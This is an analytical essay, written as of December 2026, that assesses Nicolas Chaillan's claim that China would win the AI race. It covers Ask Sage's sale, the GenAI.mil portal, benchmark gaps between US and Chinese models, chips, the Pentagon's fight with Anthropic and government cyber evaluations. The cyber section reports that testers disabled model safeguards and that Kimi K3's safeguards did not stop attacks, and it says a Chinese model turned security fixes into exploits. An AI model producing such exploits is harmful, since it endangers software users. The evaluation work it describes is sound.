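GAO, which also hears protests over federal contracts, never decided who was right. Its 18 December decision on the ChatGPT deal, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), dismissed the protest because GSA had modified an existing contract, and GAO does not review how agencies administer contracts. GAO also found that Ask Sage lacked standing because it would be only a subcontractor, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). Chaillan said the deals guaranteed "the squandering of billions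 in taxpayer dollars", but he did not support that figure.

### The sale and the launch of GenAI.mil

On 10 November 2025, BigBear.ai, a Virginia company that sells AI and data analysis to the government, announced that it would buy Ask Sage for about $250 million. Chaillan would become BigBear.ai's chief technology officer, according to CyberScoop's *BigBear.ai to buy Ask Sage, strengthening security-centric AI for federal agencies*. On 9 December, before the sale had closed, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its own portal to commercial AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and start using it.

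BigBear.ai completed its cash purchase of Ask Sage on 31 December. In *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*, the company claimed that Ask Sage had more than 100,000 users in 16,000 government teams. In *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, Koppelman and Spendley calculated that the price was ten times Ask Sage's annual recurring revenue, which implies revenue of about $25 million a year. They wrote for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated investment fund was betting that BigBear.ai's shares would fall, so their judgments need more caution than the quotations they report.

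GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini. By 2 February 2026, five of the six military branches had adopted it as their main AI platform, and the Navy had made it mandatory, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT in favor of GenAI.mil. The Army adopted the portal but kept its older tools available, which gave Ask Sage some protection.

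The number of users rose quickly, though officials did not always count them the same way. The Pentagon reported 1.1 million unique users in early February. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September it had drawn more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

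Michael's figures are doubtful. Later in June the Pentagon's AI office said over 1.6 million people had ever used the portal, so by his count nearly all of them were using it daily. According to the same Department of War statement, they had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in six months, at most about 60 each. His starting figure also looks low, because 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. He may have counted only people active in December. Even so, two million users in a week is more than half the Pentagon's workforce and about 20 times the total BigBear.ai claimed for Ask Sage.

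### Chaillan's objections to the portal

When the Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, Chaillan attacked the plan on LinkedIn. He complained that it would be only "a tabbed interface" where staff had to start over whenever they switched models. Ask Sage let users work with several models in one place. He also called the launch "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic" and said the Pentagon's chief technology officer was "as technical as my dog", Koppelman and Spendley reported.

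The complaint about the interface was reasonable. An officer who drafts a plan with one model and wants another to check it would lose time uploading the documents and explaining the task again. But this is an inconvenience the Pentagon could fix later without replacing the portal. Chaillan was also criticizing an arrangement that did not yet exist, since ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, became available only on 31 August.

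Pentagon officials made their case mainly on speed and scale. Michael said that staff had not known where to find AI tools or what the rules allowed, and that many began using the tools once the department put them on their computers. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that offering several models would prevent dependence on one vendor and let staff use the strengths of each. That argument was weak for the almost nine months when Gemini was the only model available. The Pentagon had also planned to include Claude, but a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use prevented it.

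The portal had a more serious limit, which helped Ask Sage. German found that in April 2026 it handled only unclassified work and could not search separate databases of secret files. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force had conceded in a memo about closing NIPRGPT that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need". Both points support Chaillan's view that the Pentagon still needed other products, but they do not show that a free portal for routine work was a waste.

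In a separate LinkedIn post, he accused the Air Force of retaliating against him for his public resignation in 2021 and called it "A DISGRACE!" Koppelman and Spendley did not report what the alleged retaliation was, and the military did not answer their questions. The move to GenAI.mil is poor evidence of retaliation, because the Air Force gave up its own chatbot at the same time and four other branches made the same choice. He may have meant another decision.

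### Departure from BigBear.ai

Around 1 March 2026, about two months after the sale closed, BigBear.ai announced that Chaillan was no longer its chief technology officer. GovCon Wire's *Kevin McAleenan Highlights BigBear.ai’s Strong Financial Position in 2025 Financial Report* reported that he was leaving to focus on his family and would stay on as an adviser. The company's revenue had fallen from $158.2 million in 2024 to $127.7 million in 2025.

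Chaillan was still promoting Ask Sage in April, when he told German that secure AI infrastructure for the government was "probably a $2 billion market" and that the product greatly reduced the work of compliance. But he also said new government subscriptions had leveled off since January, the month after GenAI.mil appeared. Ask Sage had 14,000 teams in April, compared with the 16,000 BigBear.ai had claimed in December. If both figures counted the same thing, Ask Sage had lost an eighth of its teams.

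On 15 July BigBear.ai said it would phase out the Ask Sage name for Pentagon customers and introduce a redesigned platform under its own brand. *BigBear.ai Launches Expanded Generative AI Platform and Capabilities* also introduced a device that runs models without an outside connection, for data classified up to Top Secret. Customers who already had contracts with AI companies would be able to pay for the platform alone. BigBear.ai was moving toward work that GenAI.mil did not do. The announcement did not mention Chaillan.

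### The conflict of interest

The four policies Chaillan attacked between 2023 and 2026 all threatened Ask Sage's sales. The Space Force pause cut off some of its users, while AI.gov, the $1 deals and GenAI.mil offered agencies cheap or free substitutes. He also used China to argue for decisions that would have helped his company, most plainly in his 2023 email to Costa.

Ask Sage cannot be the source of his views, though. In 2021, two years before the company existed, he complained about slow approvals, duplicated software and the Pentagon's failure to use commercial technology. It is just as likely that he started the company because he held those views and thought the government lacked such a tool. Its sale to 100,000 users is some evidence that he was right about the need.

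His commercial interest shows more in how he applied his principles. In 2021 he wanted the Pentagon to adopt shared tools quickly and make everyone use them. GenAI.mil was a shared tool that ran commercial models, and the Pentagon gave it to the whole workforce within weeks, yet he called it wasteful. He had also spent years attacking slow security approvals, but he protested the $1 deals partly on the grounds that the products lacked those approvals. He could answer that he had always wanted approvals to be faster, not eliminated, and that a shared tool should still be a good one. Both answers are plausible, but in each case he stressed the principle that favored Ask Sage.

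## How the prediction stands in December 2026

Chaillan made three separate claims in his interview and correction: that China already led in AI in 2021, that by 2036 to 2041 the United States would have no chance of winning, and that the United States would lose unless it changed course.

Evidence from 2021 can establish who led then, at least in areas outsiders can measure. The forecast for 2036 to 2041 can't be tested for about another decade. A clear American lead at that point would refute it, while a Chinese lead would be consistent with it but wouldn't prove that the United States never had a chance.

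Chaillan's warning that the United States would lose within 15 years unless it changed course is the hardest to refute. An American lead in 2026 does not refute it, because only five of those years have passed and the country has changed course in several ways since 2021. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A real test would require knowing whether the United States would still lead in 2036 if it had changed nothing, which nobody will be able to observe. Chaillan never said how much change would be enough, so his supporters can credit any American success to the changes.

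### Frontier models

The best publicly available models in December 2026 are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The size of the gap depends on the tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the first proprietary models to reach the same scores on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368.

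Kimi was closer than that at its launch. Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58, and ahead of Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. By early December the top closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of Kimi on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

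The gap between American and Chinese models is wider on tests that developers cannot see in advance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

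CAISI used the test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, giving equal weight to five fields. In its statistical model, the probability that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, but DeepSeek scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language.

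CAISI, a US government laboratory, committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, which reduces the risk that it chose tests to favor American companies. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a difference between public and private tests, with open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data.

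| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | About 3 months |

If Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores drop as much on private tests as those of earlier open models did, the gap in December is probably between three and seven months. These figures cover only released models, and laboratories in either country may have better unreleased ones.

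Chaillan was right that China was gaining on the US. DW (2026) reported that China's lag had shrunk from up to five years to a few months. That contradicts his claim that China led in 2021, at least for the best models. The shrinking gap gives some support to his fear about the future, but catching up is easier than overtaking. Chinese laboratories have trained models partly on the answers of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, and a leading laboratory has no stronger model to learn from. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that distillation explains only part of China's progress and that Chinese laboratories had also made genuine innovations. They could therefore take the lead, but the shrinking gap does not show that they will.

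### Chips, data centers and electricity

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips, so in 2021 Chinese laboratories depended mainly on American designs. This is strong evidence against the claim that China was ahead that year. By 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41% of the market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. It makes up for its chips' lower performance by connecting many of them into large systems, though this uses more electricity.

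China's bottleneck is manufacturing, because export controls stop its factories from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The factories use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which spoils more chips and raises the price of those that work. Chan thinks the controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later by giving it a reason to replace every foreign supplier. The US lead in computing power in 2026 may therefore not last until 2036.

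American policy has also been inconsistent. The Trump administration stopped sales of an Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. Beijing then held back purchases. Graylin noted in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese companies needed their government's approval to buy Nvidia's H200, and that Nvidia had apparently sold none there.

China has the advantage in electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, according to Chan. New American power plants often wait years for a grid connection, and the International Energy Agency expects US data centers to need about 9% of the country's electricity by 2030.

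In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", citing China's cheap energy and looser regulation. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reports that within hours Nvidia published a statement in which Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win.

Huang quickly retreated, as Chaillan had in 2021, but their explanations had little in common. Huang talked about private companies' costs, and Chaillan mostly about the Pentagon. Both had something to sell, and Huang wanted permission to sell chips in China, which he argued would keep China dependent on American technology. His remark is harder to test than Chaillan's because he gave no date.

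### Spread of use

China's case is strongest in how widely people use its models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, total downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones, and developers have built more new models from Chinese models than from American ones, according to Chan. Graylin put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese.

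Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), former White House official R. David Edelman said that some American companies were uneasy about Chinese models but used them because they cost 5% as much as American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model.

But people may download a model without using it regularly, and OpenRouter's ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. American companies also earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do.

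China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, and the Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, so these figures are better evidence of manufacturing strength than of a lead in AI. Chan still considers the American systems Waymo and Tesla's Full Self-Driving the world leaders in autonomous driving. If winning means putting AI to use across an economy, the race is undecided, though China may well be ahead in factories.

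### Military use

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that addressed Chaillan's old complaints. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a "wartime approach" to delays in security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring. Under a rule called reciprocity, one part of the department should accept a security approval that another has granted. A monthly "barrier removal board" can waive any requirement not in law. The Pentagon also wants to be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

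Seven projects are meant to set the pace, including swarms of drones and AI agents that help plan campaigns. Every service and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow them.

The evidence on whether the Pentagon now adopts AI models faster is mixed. Graylin wrote that approving a model for Secret data could take more than 12 months, and cited reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran had used a 20-month-old version of Claude. But a Pentagon official said the department had recently put a Gemini model into service within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That may have been a favorable case because Google was already an approved supplier, and one quick update does not show that the whole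 department has become faster.

The institute warned that sharing data more widely gives spies more places to attack and that the 30-day goal could increase dependence on a few companies. Its biggest doubt was whether anyone would enforce the plan, as nobody had enforced Chaillan's methods.

Much less is known about the Chinese army. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of the army's AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 for a newer and larger study. State-owned companies and defense research institutes dominated, but newer commercial suppliers also won work. The notices show a broad effort to buy AI, but not how long a product takes to reach a unit or whether it works there. Graylin says Chinese agencies have far fewer testing delays but gives no figures.

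Chaillan's central comparison, of how fast the two militaries move, remains unproved. His criticism of the Pentagon's delays has held up better, since its leaders were still trying to remove them more than four years later. But American companies kept their lead in AI models throughout those years, so slow military buying did not decide the wider race.

### Cyber

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 had placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a user ranking of text answers.

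A week later, the British and American government testing centers, UK AISI and CAISI, published much weaker hacking results for Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

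The testers also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no defenders. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking.

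Having better AI models has not made American networks safe. In the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers got into US communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration. These breaches make Chaillan's remark about "kindergarten level" defenses look reasonable. They also show that a country can be behind in AI models and still be very good at breaking into networks.

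Cheap models may now help attackers more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A government that takes months to approve an update would be exposed for much longer. That exposure is the strongest current argument for the fast software process Chaillan wanted.

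### Anthropic and the reluctant companies

Chaillan was right that the best American AI would come from private companies. He feared that they would not serve the military, but at first they served it willingly. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI later supplied models for GenAI.mil.

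The closest test of his argument came in 2026. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion at length.

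Hegseth argued that Raytheon does not tell the military where it may fire its missiles, and that such decisions belong to the government. The Pentagon also did not trust Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the company could alter the model's safeguards. He also said that an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concern that the company might disable its software.

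Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It wanted assurances against two uses it considered dangerous. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either. The immediate dispute was therefore mainly about who would set the limits on future operations, rather than about a planned one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that an unhappy customer could stop buying. The government's lawyer replied that there was a real prospect of "new red lines" and that the Pentagon had to act quickly.

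The courts have split because the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She wrote that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant that law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

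That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

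Chaillan can point to Anthropic, a leading American company that turned down terms the military considered essential. But Anthropic objected to only two uses and wanted to keep supplying the military for the rest, whereas Google had refused to continue Project Maven. Competition also limited the damage. By August, officials said, other companies' models had replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that had used it.

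The National Security Agency was harder to satisfy because it wanted Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. A recently departed official told The New York Times that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament", and the agency kept using it on an "experimental" basis. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait. A company's refusal can therefore matter when it has the best tool for a particular job, though the Pentagon's ban threatened to take more away from the military than Anthropic's own refusal did.

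### Is "race" the right word?

Some specialists reject the question of who is winning. On the Brookings podcast, Chan said that the idea of a race "flattens everything". In his view, American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any mental task a person can, while Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government. Edelman thought American officials often used the race to justify policies they already wanted. Transformer traced how technology companies had also used it to argue against regulation and for military contracts.

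Graylin argues that there is no finish line, because rivals soon copy any breakthrough. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, for example, lasted only four years. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, describes AI as a race in the Foreign Affairs article *The Real AI Race*, but argues that America needs "more than innovation" to compete.

Those who see AI as a race answer that being first could bring lasting power. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. His company would benefit from some of the policies this argument supports, such as tighter chip controls on its Chinese rivals. But the argument does not depend on Beijing's present plans, because a country that developed AI for its factories could still use it in a war. Edelman accepted that the United States must stay at the frontier, and Graylin accepted that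 export controls might buy time in a conflict.

The critics' argument most weakens Chaillan's remark that the contest was "already over", which makes little sense without a finish line. It has less force against his narrower worry about slow Pentagon approvals, which does not depend on whether the two countries are racing toward AGI.
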